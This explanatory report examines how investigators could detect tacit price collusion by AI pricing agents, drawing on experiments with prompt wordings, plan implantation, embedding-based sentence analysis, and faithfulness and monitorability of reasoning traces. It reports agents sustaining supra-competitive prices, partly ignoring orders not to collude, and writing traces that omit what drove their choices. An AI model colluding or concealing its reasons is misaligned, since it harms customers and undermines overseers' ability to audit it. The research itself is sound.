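Even with an exact copy of the firm's system, an investigator needs customers and a competitor to test it. The investigator may not have the competitor's instructions, and real demand and costs change in ways that the standard game leaves out. Keppo and colleagues say that evidence from deployed systems will be essential. Until it exists, the strength of evidence measured for a passage in the laboratory is a rough guide to its strength in a real firm's files.

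### The starting odds

The formula also needs a value for O, which experiments can help estimate. In the standard game, a firm that cuts its price from the monopoly level gains about 7.5 once, then loses about 11.4 in every later round if its rival responds by permanently charging the competitive price. The cut is unprofitable if the firm values a profit one round later at 40% or more of the same profit now. If the rival notices only half of all cuts, that threshold rises to about 57%. Keppo and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to predict that collusion is harder when one agent is impatient or can't see its rival's prices.

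Their experiments agree:

| Sellers | Average price | Rise above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Two patient agents running a larger and a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
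| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues report smaller rises for the last three markets (36%, 11% and 3%) because they measure them from 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. The competitive price falls with more sellers, to about 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31 in these markets, and the table measures rises from those prices. This makes their conclusion that five agents fail to collude less secure. Prices in that market never settled, but they did not fall to the competitive level either.

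An investigator who learns that two firms gave their agents different goals or different data should therefore start from a lower probability of collusion. The adjustment should be small for some models. With GPT-5-mini, the same differences lowered the average price from 2.31 to between 2.00 and 2.09, still above the monopoly price.

Buying from different AI companies does not guarantee that firms avoid collusion. Lee found no significant difference overall between markets with one model and markets with several, but profits depended on which models were in the market. They came close to the monopoly level (a profit gain of at least 0.6) in 19 of 20 markets that combined Gemini and Claude, in 17 of 20 with Claude alone, and in 3 of 20 with one agent from each of the four companies.

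If those shares were the starting probabilities, they would affect the final probability of collusion far more than a sentence with a strength of 1.6 would. After such a sentence, the probability would be 0.90 in the all-Claude market and 0.22 in the market with four different models.

High prices or profits do not prove collusion, though. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut a Claude agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next round only 18% of the time, which is weak evidence of punishment. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stuck at 3.00, where the agents had happened to start. That price is so far above the monopoly price that each firm earned less than half of its competitive profit, yet the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Starting odds based only on how often prices end up high would overstate how common collusion is.

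## What a firm's instructions to its agent can show

Suppose the investigator finds this line in one firm's instructions to its agent: "you must collude with your competitor and raise your prices at the same time". Somebody at the firm or its supplier wrote that line, so it is evidence of what a person intended, which an agent's own notes rarely are. It still does not prove an agreement, because the competitor never sees a line in the firm's private files. Robert Crandall's telephone call to Braniff at least invited a competitor to collude. The case becomes much stronger if the other firm's files contain a similar line, because it is hard to see why each firm would count on the other to raise its price at the same moment without some contact between them.

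Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, expect firms to avoid words like "collude with competitors" and to write "maximize revenue" or "optimize inventory" instead. In most cases, investigators will have to work with an ordinary instruction to make money.

### Two ways of asking for profit

Fish and colleagues ran the main experiment on such instructions in December 2023 and January 2024. Pairs of agents running GPT-4 played the standard game for 300 rounds and could communicate only through their prices. The researchers had first tested five models, each as the only seller, and only GPT-4 found the most profitable price.

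Every agent's instructions made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. Only the last few phrases differed. One version, here called the profit wording, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the undercutting wording, suggested "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" and stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also advised the agent to settle on a strategy only once confident that no other would earn more. Neither version mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

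Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each wording, gave both agents in a market the same one, and averaged the results over the last 50 rounds. The sentences about price wars came from these 42 markets. Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit wording led to substantially higher prices than the undercutting wording, under which prices averaged 1.69. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 experiments. Profits with the profit wording were close to the monopoly level, even though prices in some of those markets exceeded the monopoly price.

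The phrases probably changed what the agents concentrated on, not what they knew. Only the undercutting wording includes the fact that lower prices sell more, but when the researchers asked new agents whether this was true, 20 times with each wording, the agents said yes every time.

However, the experiment can't show which phrase mattered. The undercutting wording also encourages risk and exploration, and an agent that experiments more is more likely to discover that a lower price is more profitable. Part of the gap may come from better learning rather than weaker collusion. The prices above the monopoly level also suggest incomplete learning, since even a perfect cartel would earn more by lowering them.

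Small changes of wording also mattered in auctions. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. With instructions stating that lower bids mean lower payments, the average profit was 11.5% of the item's value. With instructions stating instead that higher bids are more likely to win, it was 0.6%. Both statements are true, and neither would look suspicious to a prosecutor. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann gave pricing agents instructions in English and in Portuguese, and found that the language influenced the outcome. An investigator therefore needs the exact text the agent received, not a summary or a translation.

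Fish and colleagues later tested GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-4. The median price was 1.72, and the median profit corresponded to a Δ of 0.60. The average price was higher than the median and the average Δ was lower, which suggests that prices were far too high in a few markets. The researchers used only the profit wording, so the test confirms that a newer model can keep prices high but doesn't show whether the choice of phrases still matters.

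Other experiments suggest that an instruction's wording affects market outcomes, though not equally for every model. Garra tested both wordings with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit wording, 76% of markets ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the undercutting wording. Lee and Park found that a more competitive instruction cut the upper quartile of Δ from 1.02 to 0.48 for GPT-5, while the median for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed above 1 with either instruction.

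The instructions that sound most hostile to competitors may be the least harmful to customers, so a lawyer who searches the files for aggressive language could easily pick out the wrong firm. Jain and Kiran had two firms' agents, running on Google's Gemini, decide how much of each of two products to make. When the agents were told to outperform the rival and "dominate the market", the firms had partly specialised by the fifth round. When the instructions were about efficiency, each firm had taken over one product by the second round. Each test lasted only ten rounds, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the result for GPT-4.

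### Telling an agent to collude, or not to

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that AI agents should have to pass a test of their behaviour before they make market decisions, partly because a firm's instructions reveal so little. Its agents ran on a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and played the standard game without keeping plans or notes. Each instruction had 20 runs of 300 rounds. The runs started with prices near the competitive level, and the averages cover all rounds.

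| Instruction | Average price | Units sold per firm | Profit per firm | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise long-run profit | 1.67 | 43.5 | 27.4 | 0.44 |
| The same, with a hint that cooperation pays | 1.66 | 43.4 | 26.0 | 0.32 |
| The same, with an order to collude | 1.78 | 41.5 | 29.5 | 0.61 |
| The same, with an order not to collude | 1.90 | 34.8 | 24.4 | 0.19 |
| The same, with an order not to collude and a description of how cartels work | 2.07 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 0.01 |

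The order to collude raised Δ by 0.17, barely more than chance could explain with 20 runs of each kind. The hint, which advises the agent to "work together to raise the overall price simultaneously", would look damning in court but had no clear effect. With this model, incriminating instructions matter mainly as evidence of what their author wanted, because most of the price increase over the competitive level occurred without them.

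Ordering the agents not to collude lowered Δ to 0.19, as if the firms had started to compete, but raised the average price to 1.90, almost the monopoly price. If both firms had charged a steady 1.90, each would have earned 33.7 a round and Δ would have been nearly 1. Each earned 24.4, so the prices cannot have been steady.

When two firms charge the same price, their profit rises until the price reaches 1.925 and then falls, because customers stop buying. At 1.50, each firm sells 46.8 units, makes 0.50 on each and earns 23.4. At 2.30, each firm makes 1.30 per unit, but 62% of potential customers buy nothing, so it sells only 18.8 units and earns 24.4. If half of the markets charged 1.50 and the other half 2.30, the average price would be 1.90, the average profit 23.9 and Δ 0.14, which is close to the result in the table. The real pattern may have been different, but prices did vary a lot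 between runs. The paper's margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 0.4, compared with 0.15 for the plain instruction to maximise profit.

A low Δ can therefore mean either that customers are paying competitive prices or that they are paying too much and the firms gain very little from it. Anyone using Δ to judge whether an instruction worked should also look at the price.

The paper seems to overstate these results when it presents them as evidence that collusion persists even when people forbid it. Collusion in Harrington's sense requires firms to reward and punish each other, and erratic prices are not a sign of that. The paper says that the extra instructions made the agents less rational. The model was also poor at pricing when it had no competitor to collude with. As a lone seller, it earned 72% of the available profit when told to maximise profit and 88% when told to maximise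 demand.

More capable models followed the order better. Agents running GPT-5.4 charged 1.55 by default (Δ = 0.20) and 1.47 when ordered not to collude (Δ = 0.00). Keppo and colleagues gave a similar order to GPT-5-mini, and the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost and well below the competitive price. Depending on the model, then, much the same order can leave prices near the monopoly level, make them competitive or nearly wipe out the profit, and an investigator cannot tell which to expect from reading it.

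### How strong ordinary instructions are as evidence

An instruction to maximise profit is very weak evidence of collusion because innocent firms routinely give it. If every colluding firm and 95% of other firms give it, a colluding firm is only about 1.05 times as likely to do so as another firm, and seeing the instruction raises a starting probability of collusion from 0.25 to 0.26. The instruction "price before volume" is far stronger evidence when products are nearly identical, because a firm acting alone then has little reason to stop chasing sales.

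The profit wording is slightly closer to "price before volume", since it includes a warning against sacrificing profit and no mention of sales. Fish and colleagues also ran 21 markets in which one agent had the profit wording and the other had the undercutting wording. Both agents charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the profit wording charged more than its rival and earned less. A firm that was the only one to choose this wording would therefore have been at a disadvantage, as a vitamin maker would have been if it alone had stopped rewarding extra sales.

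However, a manager who stops paying sales staff for volume knows roughly what will happen, whereas someone who writes that an agent should not undermine profitability has no reason to expect that particular wording to keep the price up. To treat the wording as an act against the firm's own interest, an investigator would have to show that the firm knew what effect it would have. Records of tests could show this, for example if the firm had tried several wordings and kept the one that discouraged price cuts. Jain and Kiran recommend that firms run such tests before they use an agent. The tests may help a firm avoid harmful wording, but they will also create a record of what it knew.

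If equal numbers of firms used the two wordings and their agents behaved like Garra's, the profit wording would be 2.9 times as common in markets with prices above the competitive level as in other markets. Using that ratio as the wording's strength as evidence of collusion would count the price twice, because the starting odds already reflect the price of 1.70.

A change in the instructions can reveal more than the instructions themselves. Suppose both firms had used the undercutting wording for a year and then deleted the sentence about lower prices in the same week, although neither costs nor demand had changed. Each would have risked losing sales unless the other made the same deletion, and the timing would need an explanation. To find such a change, an investigator needs every dated version of the instructions.

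Finding nothing suspicious in a firm's instructions is not very reassuring either. The firm can influence its prices through its choice of model without mentioning competitors, because the tendency to keep prices high is, as Lee puts it, "a property of the model".

### Whether an order not to collude shows innocence

If a firm's instructions to its agent include an order not to collude, its lawyers may present the order as proof of good faith. How much it proves depends on what a guilty firm would lose by including it. If such orders don't affect the behavior of the agent's model, a guilty firm loses nothing by adding one, and may have more reason to do so than an innocent firm that has never thought about collusion. The order then has a strength of about 1 and is almost useless as evidence for either side.

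If GPT-5.4 obeyed the order, the price would fall to the competitive level and end the arrangement the order was supposed to hide, so a firm that really used it probably wanted to compete. But in that case the price should be about 1.47, and the investigation began because it was 1.70. Perhaps the real market differs from the laboratory one, other parts of the instructions outweighed the order, or the firm added the order later. Keppo and colleagues warn that firms may have little incentive to include such an order and that authorities may be unable to verify it.

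An investigator could check logs of the exact text sent to the model in each round to see whether the order was included, then rerun the agent with and without it. If the order lowers the price in the reruns, it deserves some weight in the firm's favour. If it makes no difference, it is evidence at most that somebody at the firm hoped it would have an effect. A notice that the government is watching is harder to assess, because it might also change what the agent writes.

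The order can also count against the firm, because it shows someone there knew about the risk. A manager who forbade tacit collusion and then watched the price stay at 1.70 for months cannot easily claim never to have considered the possibility. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department has said that a company does not have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

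### Identical instructions from one vendor

Many firms will not write their own instructions. In January 2024, OpenAI opened a store where people could share customised versions of ChatGPT, which are essentially ready-made instructions. Fish and colleagues found several there for setting prices. Two competitors who chose the same one would give their agents identical instructions, even if they had never been in contact. A shared vendor is therefore an innocent explanation for matching text that would normally suggest copying or coordination.

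A shared vendor can also organise a cartel. American lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The hub deals separately with several competitors, the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors forms the rim. In *Interstate Circuit*, the cinema operator was the hub and the eight film distributors were the spokes. The rim was each distributor's decision to join a plan that it knew the others had been invited to join.

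Without an agreement connecting the spokes (the "rim"), there are only separate dealings with the same hub. In *Kotteakos* (1946), a broker, Simon Brown, helped more than thirty people obtain housing loans with false applications. The borrowers had no connection with one another, and none had a stake in whether the others got their loans. The Supreme Court held that there had been several conspiracies, not one.

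But competitors can form a rim gradually. In *Masonite* (1942), a patent holder gave companies licences that fixed their prices. Each negotiated alone and wanted its licence whatever the others did. The Court still found a conspiracy, because each company became aware, as the arrangement continued, that its contract was part of a larger scheme.

Two firms that buy the same pricing agent, each unaware of the other's purchase, are in a similar position to Brown's borrowers. The most important documents would be the vendor's sales presentations and its emails with customers, because they could show that each firm knew its competitor used the agent and expected this to raise prices. The law firm Winston & Strawn, whose advice Fish and colleagues quote, calls it a "red flag" to adopt pricing software on the understanding that others in the industry use it and that it will help stabilise prices.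 By analogy with *Masonite*, a firm that bought the agent innocently might be at risk if it later learned of its competitor's use and the expected effect on prices, and kept using the agent. Courts have not settled how much each spoke must know about the others.

A shared instruction never to undercut the vendor's other customers is much stronger evidence of a common plan than a shared instruction to maximise profit. Almost any customer would want an agent that maximises profit, but an instruction not to undercut the others benefits a firm only if they have it too.

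A shared instruction also differs from shared data. The Justice Department accused RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, of enabling landlords to share sensitive rent data and align their rents. Exchanging private data is itself a plus factor, whereas identical instructions transfer no information between firms. Jain and Kiran suggest that landlords might one day coordinate through their agents' instructions without a common system, and want the authorities to clarify when similar instructions create a risk of liability.

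In the mixed markets that Fish and colleagues ran, agents with differently worded instructions kept prices high, so sharing a vendor isn't necessary for high prices. It may still help, since agents with the profit wording charged more against a rival with the same wording than against one with the undercutting wording.

By comparing results across many firms, the vendor could also discover, as its customers cannot, that a particular sentence raises everyone's prices, and keep the sentence for that reason. If it tells its customers and they stay, the investigator has some evidence of a rim, meaning an agreement among the customers themselves. If it tells nobody, the vendor may have intended the high prices, but its customers have not agreed to anything with one another.

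## Reading an agent's plans and testing whether they drive its prices

A firm may leave its agent's instructions unchanged for months, but the agent writes new plans every round. Those plans might be keeping the price at 1.70, or they might be commentary with no effect on it. To find out, an investigator has to search far more text than anyone can read, then test whether different plans would have led to a different price. Fish and colleagues tried both with their 42 main markets, half with the profit wording and half with the undercutting wording.

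### Finding the sentences about price wars

They first split the plans into 88,419 sentences, counting each bulleted item as one. A search for "price war" or "pricing war" found 239 sentences, about one in 370. This search cannot distinguish a plan to avoid a price war from a plan to start one, so they next compared the sentences' meanings.

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The one Fish and colleagues used produces 3,072 numbers per sentence. They wrote four sentences in favour of avoiding a price war, such as "We should avoid a price war", and averaged their vectors. Four sentences in favour of starting one gave a second average. They then measured how close each of the 239 sentences was to each average, using the cosine similarity

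$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to the "avoid" average.

Fish and colleagues checked this method on 14 sentences, and it classified all of them correctly. But they had used eight of the 14 to define the averages, so only six were an independent test. Plans are also less clear-cut than the test sentences. One agent wrote down what to charge if the competitor started a price war. This expresses neither a wish to avoid a price war nor a wish to start one, but the method could only classify it as one or the other.

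Comparing meanings hardly changed the result for GPT-4, raising the profit wording's share of the sentences only from 59.8% to 60.4%. It mattered much more when Garra repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V3.1, whose plans contained 1,610 such sentences. The profit wording accounted for 53.4% of them overall, but for 73.5% of the "avoid" sentences and only 30.3% of the "start" sentences. A keyword count would have missed most of this difference.

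The "start" label is misleading, though. Garra notes that many of these sentences discuss or prepare for an aggressive response rather than advocate a price war. The "start" sentences can therefore include plans to punish a price cut, which anyone who kept only the "avoid" sentences would miss.

### Sorting every sentence

Fish and colleagues also sorted all 88,419 sentences by topic without choosing the topics in advance. They compressed each vector to 20 numbers, which kept about half of the variation between sentences, and grouped the sentences into 20 clusters with k-means. This standard procedure starts with 20 centres, assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its sentences, and repeats the last two steps. GPT-4o then wrote a four-word label for each cluster, based on the ten sentences nearest its centre.

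The cluster most typical of the undercutting wording was labeled "Continue undercutting competitor's price", and the one most typical of the profit wording was labeled "Maintain pricing within profitable range". These labels match the difference in prices between the two groups. The next most typical cluster for the profit wording was about reducing production costs, which the agents had no way to do. One agent planned to coordinate with "the production team", which did not exist.

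The labels make the clusters look more uniform than they are. Many sentences in the cluster labelled "Avoid aggressive pricing; impacts profits" express reluctance to cut prices, as the label suggests, without using the words "price war". But the sentence nearest the cluster's centre warns against charging close to the maximum. Two other clusters both advise staying within a profitable price range, and differ mainly in the size of the numbers. Fish and colleagues had multiplied all amounts of money by 3.2 in a third of their markets and by 10 in another third, in case the model reacted to the units. The clustering seems to have grouped sentences by units as well as by strategy.

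Cooperative language also does not indicate how high prices are. In Garra's markets with a deduction for overcharging, one cluster was about maintaining stable coordination around the competitive price of 1.47.

### Implanting a plan

None of this shows that the plans affect prices. The profit wording might make an agent charge more and, separately, make it write about price wars. Or the high prices might come first. An agent that has seen 100 rounds of steady profit at a price of 1.90 has good reason to write that it should keep charging 1.90.

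Studies of human managers usually can't establish whether the managers' opinions drive their prices. Fish and colleagues give the example of a survey by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which managers with lower cognitive skills favoured undercutting competitors and also charged lower prices. Their opinions may have led to the low prices, or their cognitive skills may have led to both the opinions and the prices.

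With an AI agent, a researcher can go back and change the plan. Fish and colleagues call their method implantation:

1. They took a finished market and returned it to its state just before a chosen round.
2. They replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence and erased its insights, a second file in which it recorded what it had learned about pricing.
3. They had the agent set its price again, with the same instructions and market history, and compared the result with the original price.

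The researchers used three sentences from agents with the profit wording, all about avoiding price wars. One was the line about "drastic drops in our price" that the investigator found in the files. They implanted each sentence in both agents of all 42 markets, in each of rounds 2 to 13, which gave 3 × 2 × 42 × 12 = 3,024 new prices. A second experiment used four sentences about undercutting and gave 4,032 new prices.

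| Agents' instructions | Change after a sentence about avoiding price wars | Change after a sentence about undercutting | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit wording | +0.020 | −0.050 | 0.070 |
| Undercutting wording | +0.058 | −0.025 | 0.083 |
| Both | +0.039 | −0.038 | 0.077 |

Fish and colleagues describe both overall effects as about 5% of the monopoly markup, but with a monopoly price of 1.925 and a cost of 1, they are closer to 4%.

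Fish and colleagues acknowledge that erasing the insights or losing the rest of the plans might itself have changed prices. But both experiments made the same deletions in the same rounds, and prices rose in one and fell in the other. The gap of 0.077 between them must therefore come from the instructions in the implanted sentences.

### Dispositions that the plans did not state

The sentences about price wars had less effect on agents with the profit wording. Fish and colleagues take this to mean that those agents were already disposed to avoid price wars, even though they rarely mentioned them. Likewise, agents with the undercutting wording were already disposed to undercut, so a sentence telling them to do so had less effect. If this is right, an agent may keep its price high to avoid a price war without writing anything about it that an investigator could find.

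However, the last column of the table shows that replacing an undercutting sentence with one about price wars changed the price by a similar amount in both groups. The groups differed more in their average response to the two kinds of sentence. Prices fell by about 0.015 in the group with the profit wording and rose by about 0.017 in the group with the undercutting wording. The original plans and insights may have carried part of the difference between the groups, so that deleting them brought the groups closer together. If so, the disposition was in the text, but not in sentences containing the words "price war". Deleting the text and implanting either nothing or something irrelevant would help settle this.

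*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) includes controls of this kind. Its researchers copied an agent's run at the point where it had to rely on its saved notes. They continued one copy with the notes intact, one with blank notes and one with notes from a different task. Across four kinds of task, blank notes lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points and the wrong notes by an average of 11.5.

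### How much the test proves

A rise of 0.039 is only about a sixth of the gap between the competitive price and 1.70. The plans could have more influence than this, because Fish and colleagues measured the effect on a single price, and an agent can copy a plan forward for hundreds of rounds.

A sentence from another market may also have less influence than one the agent would have written itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports tests of this in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting sentences that the researchers had written or taken from other contexts hardly changed the model's behaviour, while having the model regenerate the sentence had much larger effects. The researchers edited reasoning in progress, so the result may not apply to a file of plans.

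The test could also overstate how much plans matter. In rounds 2 to 13 an agent has little market history, so it may depend on its plans more than it does in the last 50 rounds, where Fish and colleagues measured the high prices. In their significance tests, Fish and colleagues also treat thousands of prices as separate observations, although the prices all come from 42 markets.

It is also unclear which part of the sentence affects prices. "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war" contains both an order and a reason for it. An agent that just obeyed the order would charge more whether or not it expected the competitor to retaliate. To test whether the reason matters, a researcher could implant the same order with a different reason, such as protecting the brand's image. Without that comparison, the result is stronger evidence that agents follow their plans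 than that they price high to avoid price wars.

Implanting a plan shows that a plan can change a price, but not that any particular plan in a firm's files changed one. Showing that would require rerunning the actual round many times with only that plan deleted.

### Why it matters that the agent reads its plans again

A plan that the agent reads in the next round could affect the price it sets then, and an investigator can test whether it does by changing the plan. An explanation that the agent writes after setting the price and never sees again cannot affect that price or later ones.

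In the design by Fish and colleagues, each new version of the agent's plans overwrites the last. An idea survives for 200 rounds only if the agent writes it out again each time, so it is more likely to matter to the agent's decisions than an idea left in an old file. Overwriting also means that a firm that keeps only the latest version has lost almost all of the evidence.

Fish and colleagues tested how much these files helped GPT-4 by running it as the only seller in a market. It settled on the most profitable price in 12 of 12 runs with both files, 12 of 12 with only its plans, 11 of 12 with only its insights, and 6 of 12 with neither. So the agent used what it had written, but either file alone worked about as well as both.

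Agents do not always use their notes, however. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of four kinds of agent on tasks such as web shopping and answering questions. Agents generally did much worse when the researchers removed or replaced detailed records of earlier attempts. Performance usually changed little when they corrupted short summaries of lessons learned or replaced them with meaningless symbols. In one system where the agents had only summaries, removing them lowered performance, but replacing their content with nonsense made little difference.

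A pricing agent has both kinds of material: a detailed market history, and plans and insights that resemble the summaries. Zhao and colleagues give some reason to suspect that the history affects its prices more than the plans and insights do. But they measured task success, and an agent may change its decisions without doing any worse. For example, small price changes near the monopoly price barely affect profit. The larger effects in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* came from agents that were trained to use their notes, so the influence of plans and insights probably differs from system to system.

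Plans that an agent writes for a single decision are weaker evidence. In *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), four older models, including GPT-4o, wrote a short plan before bidding in a one-off auction. Someone who read only the plans would have misjudged how two changes to the instructions affected the bids. Laying out the possible payoffs cut bidding errors by about half, but the plans showed no matching improvement on the researchers' measures of strategic understanding. Asking the models to consider the worst case changed the plans but did not detectably improve the bids.

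### Keywords, vectors and model judges

An investigator with tens of thousands of sentences to read needs software to go through most of them. Keyword searches take little computing and anyone can repeat them exactly, but they produce false hits. When Garra searched plans for signs that agents had noticed a hidden regulator, "fine" matched "refine" and "regulat" matched "self-regulation". Most uses of "penalty" referred to sales lost by charging more than the competitor. Keyword searches also miss paraphrases, such as one agent's plan to avoid "intense price competition".

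Comparing vectors catches many paraphrases, but it can be better at matching sentences by topic than by their attitude to that topic. The cluster with warnings against both low and high prices is an example. The results also depend on which reference sentences the researcher chooses. Neither Fish and colleagues' check on 14 sentences nor Garra's examples of false hits measures how often a method agrees with human readers on a representative sample of plans.

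The third option is to have another language model judge each passage by answering a question about it. A judge can take context into account, but its answers depend heavily on the exact question. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three methods on 10,276 reasoning traces in which a model had changed its answer to match a misleading hint. Each method checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint's role. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces. A combined method, which accepted every keyword match and sent the rest to three model judges, found one in 82.6%. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found one in 69.7%.

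The combined method and the single judge agreed on 73.1% of traces, which sounds better than it is. Both answered yes so often that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 63%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this case it was 0.28.

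Much of the disagreement was over whether a model had relied on a hint or only mentioned it. For hints that played on a model's tendency to please people, the combined method found 883 acknowledgements that the single judge rejected, while the single judge found only two that the combined method rejected. A plan can likewise mention a price war while the price depends on something else. Mentions are easy to count, but an investigator needs to know whether the agent relied on the idea. *Lie to Me* (2026), which used the same combined method, checked it against the single model judge but not against human labels, so it is unclear which figure is closest to what a careful reader would have found.

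In studies that compared judges with people, the level of agreement depended on the question. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a judge decided whether a model was mainly trying to solve a mathematics problem or had concluded that it was unsolvable. On 100 traces, the judge's agreement with each of two people had a kappa of 0.94, almost as high as their agreement with each other (0.96). In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a panel of judges decided whether models' responses were permissive. On 100 cases, the panel's kappa was 0.71 with one person and 0.81 with the other, compared with 0.68 between the two people. When the responses were scored again with the reasoning traces hidden, 94% of the labels stayed the same. Hiding the traces is a useful precaution when the aim is to classify what an agent did, because a persuasive trace could influence the judge.

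Judging collusion is harder. *Colosseum* (2026) measured how similarly a judge's and three people's collusion scores ranked 36 transcripts (1 means identical rankings). Agreement was 0.67 with a simple scoring guide but only 0.37 and 0.42 with two more detailed ones, even though a more detailed guide may look more rigorous in a legal case. The judge agreed with the human consensus about as well as an individual person did, but 36 transcripts are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

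When statements are as rare as those about price wars, even an accurate judge can produce more false hits than real ones. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of the other sentences in the plans in Fish and colleagues' study, it would add about 880 false hits to the 239 real ones. A random sample of 100 sentences would probably not reveal the problem, because most such samples would contain no sentence about price wars. People would need to check many of the flagged sentences to see how many were flagged wrongly, and many more of the unflagged ones to see what the judge missed.

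## Comparing what agents write with what they do

Finding every sentence about price wars in an agent's files does not show whether the agent acts on those sentences. The plans that Fish and colleagues implanted did shift prices, so written plans can affect what an agent charges. But the reasons an agent gives for charging 1.70 may still differ from what produced that price. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what determines its action.

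### What models leave out

Most measurements of faithfulness come from quizzes rather than markets. A researcher adds a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning trace acknowledges the hint. In the best-known study, from 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me*.

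When *Lie to Me* repeated the test with 12 open models in 2026, the average faithfulness score was much higher, at 69.7%, with a range of 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%. The difference from Chen and colleagues' figure is probably due more to the test than to the model, because the newer hints were more explicit and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The provider may also have updated the model. A faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence about a pricing agent unless the test resembles pricing.

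How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those that described the answer as one they had given before. This is worrying for anyone reading a pricing agent's traces, because an agent's own past prices are among the things most likely to influence its next one. An agent could keep charging 1.70 mainly because it charged 1.70 yesterday, but explain the price in its trace as a response to customer demand.

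A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. If pricing agents behave similarly, the explanation an agent gives its manager will omit much more than its reasoning does, and a firm that keeps only the explanations will have the less informative record.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to an investigator. Suppose an agent writes about price wars only in markets where it is colluding, but the remarks have no effect on its prices. The remarks would be excellent evidence of collusion even though they are unfaithful. The investigator needs monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's conduct from its reasoning trace.

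Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give an example of each property without clear evidence of the other. In a study of reasoning about security vulnerabilities, they found information inside the models that influenced the output, but a monitor that read the traces did no better than always guessing the more common answer. In a study of hints from authority figures, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internal activity failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites an evaluation that found most current frontier models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". None of this work concerns prices, so it doesn't establish how well a reader could spot collusion.

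### Stated causes and stated intentions

Lee and Park studied this question using the standard pricing game. They ran nine models in two-firm markets, for six or ten runs of 300 rounds per model, and compared the agents' reasoning with their prices in two ways.

In one comparison, Lee and Park compared the causes stated in the agent's traces with causes inferred from the numbers. Another language model read the trace from each round and listed its causal claims, for example that a lower price increases sales. Lee and Park kept any claim that appeared in at least five of the 300 rounds. To infer causes from the numbers, they mainly used a test called Granger causality. Under this test, the competitor's price counts as a cause of the agent's price if adding the competitor's past prices to the agent's own past prices improves a forecast of the agent's next price.

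This gives two diagrams of links between four variables: the agent's price, its competitor's price, its sales and its profit. The score for how well they agree is

$$C = \frac{1 + 3J + 2\varphi}{6}$$

where $J$ is the share of all links that appear in both diagrams and $\varphi$ is the share of those common links that point the same way. The score is 1 for identical diagrams and about 0.17 for diagrams with nothing in common. GPT-5 had the highest score, 0.94, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of the lowest, 0.68.

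A high score mostly shows that the agent understands the market. Price affects sales and sales affect profit, so a competent agent will describe those links correctly whether or not it is colluding. The model that read the traces also looked for claims about long-term cooperation and the risk of a price war, which would interest an investigator most. The score leaves these claims out because they have no counterpart in the price data.

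A low score is also hard to interpret, because the Granger test works only when prices vary. If two agents both charge 1.90 in every round, past prices cannot improve the forecast, and the test detects no link between them even if each would retaliate at once against a price cut. Something like this may have happened to Sonnet in a version of the experiment with three firms, where its prices could settle near the monopoly level within 20 rounds. In one representative run, each agent's reasoning referred to both competitors, which gives six links, but the test detected only one of them in the prices. The reasoning may still have accurately indicated how the agents would have responded to a price cut.

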